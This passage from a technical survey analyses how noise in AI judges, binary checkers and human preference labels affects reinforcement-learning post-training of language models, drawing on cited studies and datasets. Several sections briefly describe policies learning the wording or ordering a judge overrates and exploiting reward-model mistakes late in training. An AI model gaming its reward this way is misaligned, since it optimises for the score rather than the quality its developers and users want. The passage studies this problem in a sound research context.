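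If rescoring can change a score by half a point, the gaps in the first group are probably error and those in the second are probably real. Training treats both the same. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) omits the division by the group's standard deviation for this reason. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, normalization keeps only the sign of the gap.

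The relation between observed and true advantages follows from the reliability. Let the universe scores in a large group have variance $\sigma^2_u$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2_e$. Subtracting a constant or dividing by one doesn't affect a correlation, so

$$\text{corr}(\hat A, A) = \frac{\text{Cov}(u+e,\,u)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_e}\;\sigma_u} = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_e}} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

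At a reliability of 0.25, the correlation between measured and true advantages is 0.5. An answer whose true advantage is +1 gets +0.5 on average, with a typical error of 0.87. If all the answers are equally good, the advantages are entirely error, but their standard deviation is still 1.

Leaving out the division wouldn't raise this correlation, but it would improve how prompts are weighted relative to each other. Suppose the error variance is 0.75 on two prompts, while the universe scores have a variance of 4 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Without the division, the average squared advantage is 4.75 on the first prompt and 0.76 on the second. With it, the average is 1 on both, so the policy moves just as far on the second prompt, where error makes up 99% of that average, as on the first, where it makes up 16%.

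*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the corresponding result for the gradient: under normalization, the smallest possible error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving that variance doubles the minimum error if the noise stays the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that normalization helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together, and reports experiments in which removing it improved results.

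Yes-or-no scores limit how much dividing by a group's standard deviation can magnify errors. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for such scores the size of the normalized update is proportional to the standard deviation, so a group that splits evenly still counts for more than one that nearly agrees. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four answers pass and 0.33 if one does. Li and colleagues calculate that the divisor can vary only by a factor of 1.51 unless all eight agree.

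Averaging several people's yes-or-no scores removes that protection. Suppose only one of the model's lists contains a film that anybody recommended, and only one person out of 40 named it. The film's average score is 1/40 and the standard deviation is tiny, so normalization gives the list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the film. Li and colleagues call this a worst case. One of their runs with averaged scores and normalization broke down, but another trained well once they controlled the length of the lists.

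### How often the push has the right direction

Training does the opposite of what the developer wants when an advantage has the wrong sign. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often an AI judge's errors cause this if they are independent and normally distributed. An answer's own error is part of the group average, so subtracting the average reduces the error variance from $\sigma^2_e$ to $\sigma^2_e(1-1/G)$. For an answer whose true score is one standard deviation from the group's mean,

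$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true scores in the group divided by the error variance. In a group of eight, the probability is 78% at a ratio of 0.5, 86% at 1 and 98% at 4. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5.

These figures are optimistic, as Zheng and colleagues say, because most answers lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation. If true scores are normally distributed, the average over all answers at a ratio of 1 is only about 75%. They also warn that correlated errors among answers to the same prompt make the problem worse, but an error that all eight scores share cancels out. The harmful errors are those that vary with a difference between the answers, such as length.

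### The highest score is usually too high

Choosing the answer with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high, even if every score is unbiased. Among eight equally good answers with independent normal errors, the highest score is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true value.

When the answers do differ in quality, selection helps, but by less than the difference in scores. In the worked example with one rater, observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.25. The highest-scoring of eight answers scores 1.42 points above average, of which 0.36 is quality and 1.07 is error. Perfect scoring would have found an answer 0.71 points better than average, so selection with the noisy rater achieves half of the possible gain. A developer who wants to know how good the chosen answer is can have it scored again, because the error in the new score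 did not affect the choice.

### Errors that the policy can learn

The case for doing nothing also fails if the errors do not average zero for every answer. Suppose that an answer $y$ gets an average bonus $b(y)$ that it does not deserve. The expected update then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] \;\propto\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[b(y)]$$

Training raises undeserved reward just as it raises quality. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of prompts, but a bias that always favours the same habit grows in proportion to the number of prompts. If each gap has a bias of 0.05 and a typical random error of 1.22, the total bias exceeds the typical total random error after about 600 prompts.

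Having a judge score the same text repeatedly can miss such errors entirely. Zheng and colleagues studied judges of travel plans for groups of two to eight people whose wishes conflict. Each judge scored 60 plans five times without changes, then scored 55 rewritten versions of each plan. The rewrites changed the order, wording or formatting but were meant to preserve the content. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical scores to identical text. Yet for medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the variance of its scores across the rewritten versions was about 1.5 to 1.7, on a scale from 1 to 10. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers moved one score from 3.5 to 5.5.

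This judge's standard error would be zero if it were estimated only from exact repeats. But the policy chooses the order and wording of its own answers, so it can learn whichever presentation the judge prefers.

Part of the problem is that a judge must do two jobs at once. It has to estimate how satisfied each traveller would be, $u_i$, and it has to decide how much weight, $w_i$, that traveller's satisfaction should have. If the judge makes errors $\delta_i$ in the satisfactions and $\eta_i$ in the weights, and there is a leftover error $\epsilon$, its score is

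$$\hat R = \sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)(u_i + \delta_i) + \epsilon$$

With independent errors that average zero, the variance has three main terms and a smaller one for the product of the two kinds of error:

$$\text{Var}(\hat R) = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma^2_{\delta_i}}_{\text{satisfaction}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Big)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2_\epsilon}_{\text{leftover}} + \sum_i \sigma^2_{\eta_i}\sigma^2_{\delta_i}$$

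The weights add up to 1, so if everyone is equally satisfied, shifting weight from one person to another does not change the score. The more people's satisfaction differs, the more a shift affects the score. In one plan for five travellers, the judge rated their satisfaction at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. Changing each weight by at most about 0.07 lowered the plan's score by 0.69.

That case was unusual. Shifts in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores, so most of the inconsistency had other causes. For groups of eight people, these shifts typically moved a score by 14% of the standard deviation among scores.

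Averaging many scores from the judge doesn't solve this, because the average converges on the judge's own typical weights, which may not be the ones the developer wants. Zheng and colleagues instead fix the weights from the travellers' requests before any plan is scored. A policy trained this way reached 7.07 on a measure of the group's satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for one trained on the judge's single overall score and 6.17 before this training. The new reward also puts more weight on travellers who are hard to satisfy, so lower noise may not be the only reason for the improvement.

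### Yes-or-no rewards

Errors in a yes-or-no score can't average zero for each answer. A checker can only mark a correct answer down and a wrong answer up. If it rejects correct answers at a rate $\rho^-$ and accepts wrong ones at a rate $\rho^+$, their average scores are $1-\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$, and the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

An error-free checker would score correct answers 1 point higher than wrong ones. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the average gap falls to 0.5. Without normalization, the expected update then has the right direction but half the size.

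In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model a whole training run with normalization. In their model, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero if $J$ is positive, stays constant if $J$ is zero, and rises towards one if $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, noise slows training without changing where it ends. At $J = 0.5$, they estimate that the policy needs about twice as many steps.

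They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python while deliberately flipping the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
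| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change in direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The runs stopped while the noisier ones were still behind, so they did not test the claim that noise leaves the end point unchanged. The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also show that $J$ alone does not determine the speed of learning. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is smaller when the checker passes very few answers. At the starting accuracy, Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that learning should begin about 2.3 times as fast when all the errors are wrongful rejections. The observed gain was 1.8 times as large.

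In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that noise leads to a strictly worse end point. The results differ because their training includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting version. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the policy settles closer to where it began. Rad and colleagues find the same when they add a penalty to their model. Without normalization, a developer could restore the original balance by multiplying the penalty by $J$.

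El Mansouri and colleagues correct the reward instead. They first estimate the two error rates on examples with known answers, then replace each observed score $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

For the checker with error rates of 20% and 30%, the correction changes a pass to 1.6 and a fail to −0.4. A correct answer then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they should. The pass and fail scores are now twice as far apart, so the correction has doubled the random variation along with the signal.

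Normalization would undo this correction, because subtracting one constant from every score and dividing by another leaves normalized advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the scores with an estimate of what it would be without the errors. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics with one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with only the scores corrected, and 79.1% with both corrections.

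Without normalization, the largest gain with a real reward model was from 52.5% to 59.2%, for Llama-3.2-1B. The authors applied the same two error rates to every prompt, so the correction amounts to increasing the reward relative to the KL penalty. A better-tuned penalty or learning rate might have achieved some of the same gain. With artificial errors, some corrected runs beat training on error-free rewards, in one case by 71.0% to 65.7%. Removing noise cannot explain this, and the authors suggest that the correction also acts as regularization.

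### Shrink the gap or ignore it

When scores can take many values, the developer can use the size of an observed gap to estimate the true one. Let the true gap be $D$ and the observed gap $X = D + E$, with both parts normally distributed around zero and independent. The best estimate of $D$ is then a straight line in $X$ whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid X] = \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(D)+\text{Var}(E)}\,X = \text{reliability} \times X$$

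In the worked example with one rater, an observed gap of 2.40 gives an estimated true gap of 0.60.

Multiplying every reward gap by its reliability changes little if reliability is the same on every prompt. Multiplying every advantage by 0.25 is the same as using a quarter of the learning rate, and training still pushes the policy towards the same answers. The only difference is that a KL penalty, if there is one, becomes stronger relative to the reward and keeps the policy closer to the starting policy.

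Shrinking observed gaps toward zero matters when reliability differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have an observed gap of 1, with a reliability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The best estimates of the true gaps are 0.9 and 0.1, so the first gap should count nine times as much. Normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, doesn't reliably produce these weights. If errors are equally large on every prompt, the prompts with the widest spread of scores are the most reliable, but normalization reduces their weight. If the answers differ equally in quality on every prompt and only the errors vary, the prompts with the widest spread are the least reliable. Normalization then correctly reduces their weight, but by too little, because shrinkage divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

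Unshrunk gaps are correct on average for every prompt. Shrinking them prompt by prompt gives less weight to subjects that are hard to judge, so the policy learns less about those subjects, however important they are. This bias is not visible in the estimate for a single gap. The developer accepts it to reduce variance, which makes more sense when training is short than when there are enough prompts for the errors to cancel. The developer also needs repeated scores to estimate each reliability, and usually has to pool them over many similar prompts.

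A hard cut-off sets gaps to zero unless they exceed a threshold, and leaves the rest unchanged. When the true gap is 0.5 and one rater scores both answers, a threshold of 2.40 on the observed gap reduces the average push on the policy from 0.50 to 0.15, but reduces its standard deviation only from 1.22 to 0.76. The developer would therefore need about 4.2 times as many prompts to be as sure of moving the policy in the right direction as without the cut-off.

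The cut-off does better if most pairs are exact ties and a few differ greatly. Suppose that 90% of pairs have no true gap, 10% have a true gap of 4 points in either direction, and the typical error is still 1.22. The best estimate of the true gap is then 0.02 when the observed gap is 1, 1.8 when it is 3, and 3.7 when it is 4, which is close to a cut-off with a gradual edge. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires knowing how true gaps are distributed, not just the standard error.

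### Replacing an uncertain score with a single number

Shrinkage treats errors as equally likely in both directions. A developer who worries that the policy will seek out answers that the reward model overrates may want to lower uncertain scores instead. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should stand in for a reward known only as a probability distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a normal distribution and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, they derive two answers:

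$$\tilde r_{\text{optimistic}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \qquad\qquad \tilde r_{\text{robust}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The optimistic formula arises because the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. This function curves upwards, so if $r$ might be a point higher or a point lower, the higher value adds more to the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the lower one takes away. In the robust formula, an adversary picks the reward distribution and is penalized for departing from the developer's beliefs. The adversary can do more damage where those beliefs are vague.

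For example, answer A might have a score of 7.1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and answer B a score of 7.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimistic scores are 7.11 for A and 7.45 for B, and the robust scores are 7.09 and 6.95. The two formulas rank the answers in opposite orders. If both answers were equally uncertain, the corrections would cancel and the gap would stay at 0.1 under either formula.

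Three common ways of combining scores from several reward models are related to the robust formula. The formula becomes the plain average of the models' scores as $\beta$ grows very large, and its general version becomes the lowest score any model gave as $\beta$ approaches zero. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula subtracts $1/(2\beta)$ times their variance from the average. That multiplier requires the adversary's cost and the KL penalty to use the same $\beta$, as Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity.

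A developer who only wants the highest expected quality, less the penalty, should use the mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward and uncertainty about it has no effect. The robust formula protects against an exploitable reward model, but only if the variance is well estimated. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimated variance at about 71% with five reward models. Models that share a mistake will also agree with each other, so their variance will be small where protection is most needed.

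### The price of flat rewards

Cut-offs and strong shrinkage make rewards flatter, and flat rewards slow down learning even when they contain no error. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for training without normalization. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt. The time that training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

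$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Making every gap ten times smaller divides the variance by 100 and raises this minimum time by a factor of 4.6. High accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, doesn't prevent this slowdown, because a model can rank every pair correctly with arbitrarily small gaps. A second theorem shows that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer far above the others.

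In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the measure of true quality. By shrinking its reward gaps without changing any rankings, they made a perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of 0.11. They compared it with five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The policy, Pythia-2.8B, improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but all of these correlations are based on a handful of reward models.

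The advantage of the less accurate reward models was greatest early in training. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with these models and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes. Accuracy is also what matters when the developer just picks the best of several answers, because that choice depends only on how the reward model ranks them.

These reward models give the same answer the same score each time, so all of their reward variance comes from stable differences between answers. Error that changed with each rescoring would also raise the measured variance, but it would add nothing to the expected update, so removing gaps that are purely this kind of error would not slow learning. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the rewards by a constant left the trends unchanged, and they point out that scaling also amplifies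 the noise from estimating an update from a few sampled answers.

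## Repeat ratings by people: how stable preference labels are

How training should treat a small gap depends on how much of the gap is chance. For human ratings, a researcher can estimate this by having the same person rate the same answer twice or by having several people rate it once each. The two designs measure different things. Repeat ratings by the same person split the residual of the generalizability model into the rater-by-answer component, $\sigma^2_{ar}$, which is the rater's lasting taste for particular answers, and chance, $\sigma^2_e$, which changes between occasions.

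| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One person rates each answer twice | chance, $\sigma^2_e$ | quality of the answer, severity and taste of the rater |
| Several people rate every answer once | quality, $\sigma^2_a$, and severity, $\sigma^2_r$ | taste and chance |
| Several people rate every answer twice | all four | none of the four |

The third design is rare. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, widely used preference datasets seldom have anyone rate the same output again, so much of the evidence on repeat ratings comes from small samples or accidental repeats in the data.

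### The same person, asked again

The PRISM dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains some accidental repeat ratings. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, chatted with language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. Each opening prompt got up to four replies from different models, and occasionally two models gave identical replies, so the participant rated the same text twice.

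Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated identical replies. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. They also found 40 replies that at least two people had rated, and the highest and lowest scores for each reply were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people who asked whether God exists and got the reply "yes" rated it 71, 17 and 17.

The mean of 5.8 and the standard deviation of 9.3 imply a standard error of measurement of about 7.7 points for one person's rating, and a smallest resolvable gap of about 21. That gap assumes normally distributed errors, but half of the repeats differed by a point or less while a few were far apart. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating differences below 5 to 10 points as ties. That threshold may be too low, because nearly all the identical replies answered a single prompt and the person could probably see them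 together. Such repeats measure how precisely people place a slider, but give little evidence of whether they would hold the same opinion a week later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for less stable ratings in PRISM and a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues matched similar prompts. They used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and paired prompts whose lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

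Neither percentage is an error rate. The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms all come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the two prompts differ in meaning, so careful raters should score them differently. For PRISM, a robustness check at the same similarity threshold has 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. Participants had only about six conversations each, probably too few to produce that many pairs unless the check compared different replies to the same prompt, and those replies may well deserve different scores.

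In the 44 clearest cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. (These are not the same 44 cases that Kirk and colleagues reported, most of which involve two models.) One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same accurate explanation of geocaching rules at both 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by whether anyone could plausibly hold a lasting preference about such content. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences the rater constructed on the spot, and four to be artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference.

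These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points, so the average difference of 35 partly reflects the selection. They say the ratings came from separate occasions, but after the first turn PRISM shows two replies from the same model together, so some of these ratings may have come from a single screen. In that case, carelessness is a more likely explanation than a change of mind.

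### Same request, different words

In three of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two prompts to be the same request in different words. For these three pairs, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

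The individual pairs are more informative than the total. For two questions about how security researchers take apart an app, 22% of people gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. Some people rated the first wording higher and others the second, so the differences nearly cancelled. For the reactor prompts, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters won't remove that 15-point shift. It may be a systematic effect of the wording, or the two requests may not be quite equivalent, since a single researcher decided which pairs were. On a third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% gave scores that far apart. Both averages were 6.2, so most people's two scores had little room to differ.

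Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. They use "inconsistent" in a different sense here, based on how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to add these two counts together, whereas removing the less consistent half alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

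The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which by itself would move some prompts past 50. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. The scale's upper limit could explain part of the pattern, because someone who scores nearly every self-harm prompt close to 100 can't vary much within that theme. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

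### From agreement to accuracy

A planned retest avoids most of these problems. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

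| First judgment | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

To turn agreement into accuracy, suppose that a rater has a usual side for each pair and that every judgment lands on it with the same probability $p$. Two independent judgments agree if both land on the usual side or both miss it:

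$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 68% gives $p = 0.80$, so about one label in five is wrong by the rater's own standard. For "much better" labels, $p$ is 0.85, and for "slightly better" labels it is 0.71. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall $p$ runs from about 0.69 to 0.88, and it would be wider if it accounted for differences in consistency among the ten raters. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

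The 80% estimate of average accuracy depends on the assumption that $p$ is constant. If the rater is instead certain about 36% of the pairs and guesses on the other 64%, agreement is still 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but average accuracy is only 68%. For a given agreement $A$, average accuracy can lie anywhere between $A$ and the value from the formula. The difference matters for training because labels that are all 80% accurate deserve equal weight, whereas if 64% are guesses, the developer gains by finding and discarding them.

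Two features of this retest bias the estimate in opposite directions. People may remember what they chose three days ago, which raises agreement without making their judgments more accurate. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so people may have switched to a tie in some of the 24 mismatches. If they did so in half of them, 51 of the 63 remaining pairs would match, and $p$ would be 0.89.

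After the retest, the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to fit and test their reward model, which left 291 pairs and discarded 57% of the stated preferences. The discarded labels may still have been informative, since an accuracy of 71% is well above guessing. The reward model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, which the paper describes as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. A model can exceed retest consistency, because that figure compares two noisy labels, both of which can be wrong. If the formula holds, a model that always picked the rater's usual side would match 85% of the labels.

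### Several people, asked once

Agreement between different people has been modest since the early days of RLHF. In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, one of the first language models trained this way, OpenAI researchers reported that the people who labeled its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had labeled none of that data, agreed among themselves about 77% of the time.

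Newer figures are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so researchers often report kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

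For the research reports, this gives (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.428. Agreement was higher on law (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for models that learn from these labels, but a model could exceed it, just as a model could exceed retest consistency. If the experts tend to favor the same report and each chooses it with probability 0.83, a model that always chose that report would match 92% of the majority votes.

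For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets that had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call one answer significantly better or slightly better, or call the pair tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Quadratic weighting counts a two-step disagreement four times as much as a one-step disagreement, and it brings kappa close to the reliability of a single rating. If all disagreement counts as error, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.59 for the average of MultiPref's four raters.

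People also preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs in which every preference was slight. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was strongly preferred by at least one person.

### How many people it takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes it takes to tell which of two language models people prefer. If a share $\tfrac12 + \delta$ of voters prefer the better model, the number needed to detect this 90% of the time at the 5% level is

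$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Reliably detecting a 60% preference takes 263 votes. With only 96, the expected result just reaches significance at the 5% level, so about half of all studies of that size would miss the difference. Detecting the 52.5% preference that corresponds to scores of 7.1 and 7.2 takes about 4,200 votes.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, using the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes after excluding ties. At the median margin, 26 votes would be enough to separate two models. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median pair among them would need 506 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, the median pair needed 32 votes. This is slightly more than on Chatbot Arena, even though preferences varied less from one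 question to the next and Lee expects a fixed set to make models easier to separate. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median pair among them would need 1,878 votes.

Close margins also turned up for programming, even though voters could run the code. Of 66 pairs of models on BigCodeArena, 27 had margins of 0.10 or less. But some of these pairs had as few as ten votes. With ten votes the standard error is about 0.16, so an estimated margin of 0.10 is weak evidence of the real margin.

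All these numbers assume independent votes. Lee tested for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost none, but over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models had only one vote, so the test had little chance of detecting any. Lee calculates that a margin of 0.05 needs 1,051 independent votes, but that no number of votes is enough if every pair of votes has a correlation of even 0.001.

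Voters often know when a difference is small. On Chatbot Arena, the median share of ties was 11.4% across all 34 model pairs and 21.1% among the close ones. Discarding ties makes close models look further apart. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each side, the margin at the 10th percentile fell from 0.133 to 0.105, which raises the number of votes needed by about 60%. Developers can also use ties as labels when training a reward model, but forcing voters to choose a side loses this information.

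### Error or a difference in values?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and ambiguous requests explain most disagreement between raters. They therefore argue that most dissenting labels are not noise, although the usual majority vote treats them that way. They read samples of the conflicting pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref conflicts and 44% of the HelpSteer2 conflicts. An unclear prompt played a part in about a fifth of both, and mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

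The classification shows that people had understandable reasons to disagree, but each person judged a pair only once, so we can't tell whether they would disagree in the same way next week. Someone who chose the shorter answer may always prefer short answers or may have been in a hurry that day.

Combining the two designs would settle this. For a given pair, let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ chooses answer A. The chance that one person makes the same choice twice, averaged over people, exceeds the chance that two different people agree by

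$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}} = 2\,\text{Var}(p_i)$$

If everyone has the same $p_i$, the difference is zero and all the disagreement is due to chance. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, the difference is 50 percentage points and none of the disagreement is due to chance. None of these studies measured both rates on the same preference comparisons. The memory study's 68% can't be meaningfully compared with the 71.4% for research reports, because the people, questions and scales all differ.

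Two studies come close, and both suggest that people differ in lasting ways. In PRISM, ratings of the duplicate replies differed by 5.8 points when they came from the same person and by 35.4 when they came from different people. That gap overstates differences in taste because some people use the slider more generously than others, and because more than two people rated some of the replies. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between people was only 0.33 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does. But people may be steadier at judging similarity than at choosing the better answer.

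If the differences are lasting, the traits researchers usually record explain only a small part of them. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. They rightly call this pattern systematic, since chance alone would rarely produce it. After accounting for the prompts, most of the remaining variance could be personal taste or chance, and a single rating per prompt can't separate the two.

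Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits cases such as a 356-word answer against a 53-word one, where raters could easily have a lasting preference. Ghafouri and colleagues' examples show that it fails for some labels, such as ratings of a greeting.

Reward models trained on combined labels don't represent disagreement between raters well. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict each answer's combined score. The average reward gap between two answers was 1.57 points where people agreed on which was better, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 where most called the pair a tie. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as much for taking one side of a real conflict as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

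### Whose judgment the score represents

How much of the variance counts as error depends partly on whose judgment the score should represent, even if taste and chance are measured perfectly. In the worked example, the answer variance was 0.25 and the residual variance was 0.75. Suppose a retest shows that the residual splits into 0.45 from lasting taste and 0.30 from chance. Suppose also that the same people rate both answers, so that differences in their severity cancel.

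| Ratings collected | Whom the score represents | Signal variance | Error variance | Reliability | Smallest resolvable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | everyone in the pool | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.40 |
| One person, once | that person | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| Five people, once each | everyone in the pool | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| Five people, once each | those five people | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

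The ratings in the first two rows are identical, but they serve different purposes. One person's taste counts as error when the model should please everyone in the pool, because it reflects who happened to do the rating, but it is what the developer of a personal assistant wants to learn. The last two rows differ in the same way. Five doctors may be a sample of the profession, or they may be the committee whose judgment defines a good medical answer.

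The choice also determines which kind of repeat rating is worth collecting. Asking one person repeatedly reduces only the chance component. With enough repeats, the smallest resolvable gap can become as small as the developer likes if the score represents only that person. But if it represents everyone, the person's own taste remains in the average and keeps the gap from falling below 1.86, so the developer can reduce it further only by asking other people.

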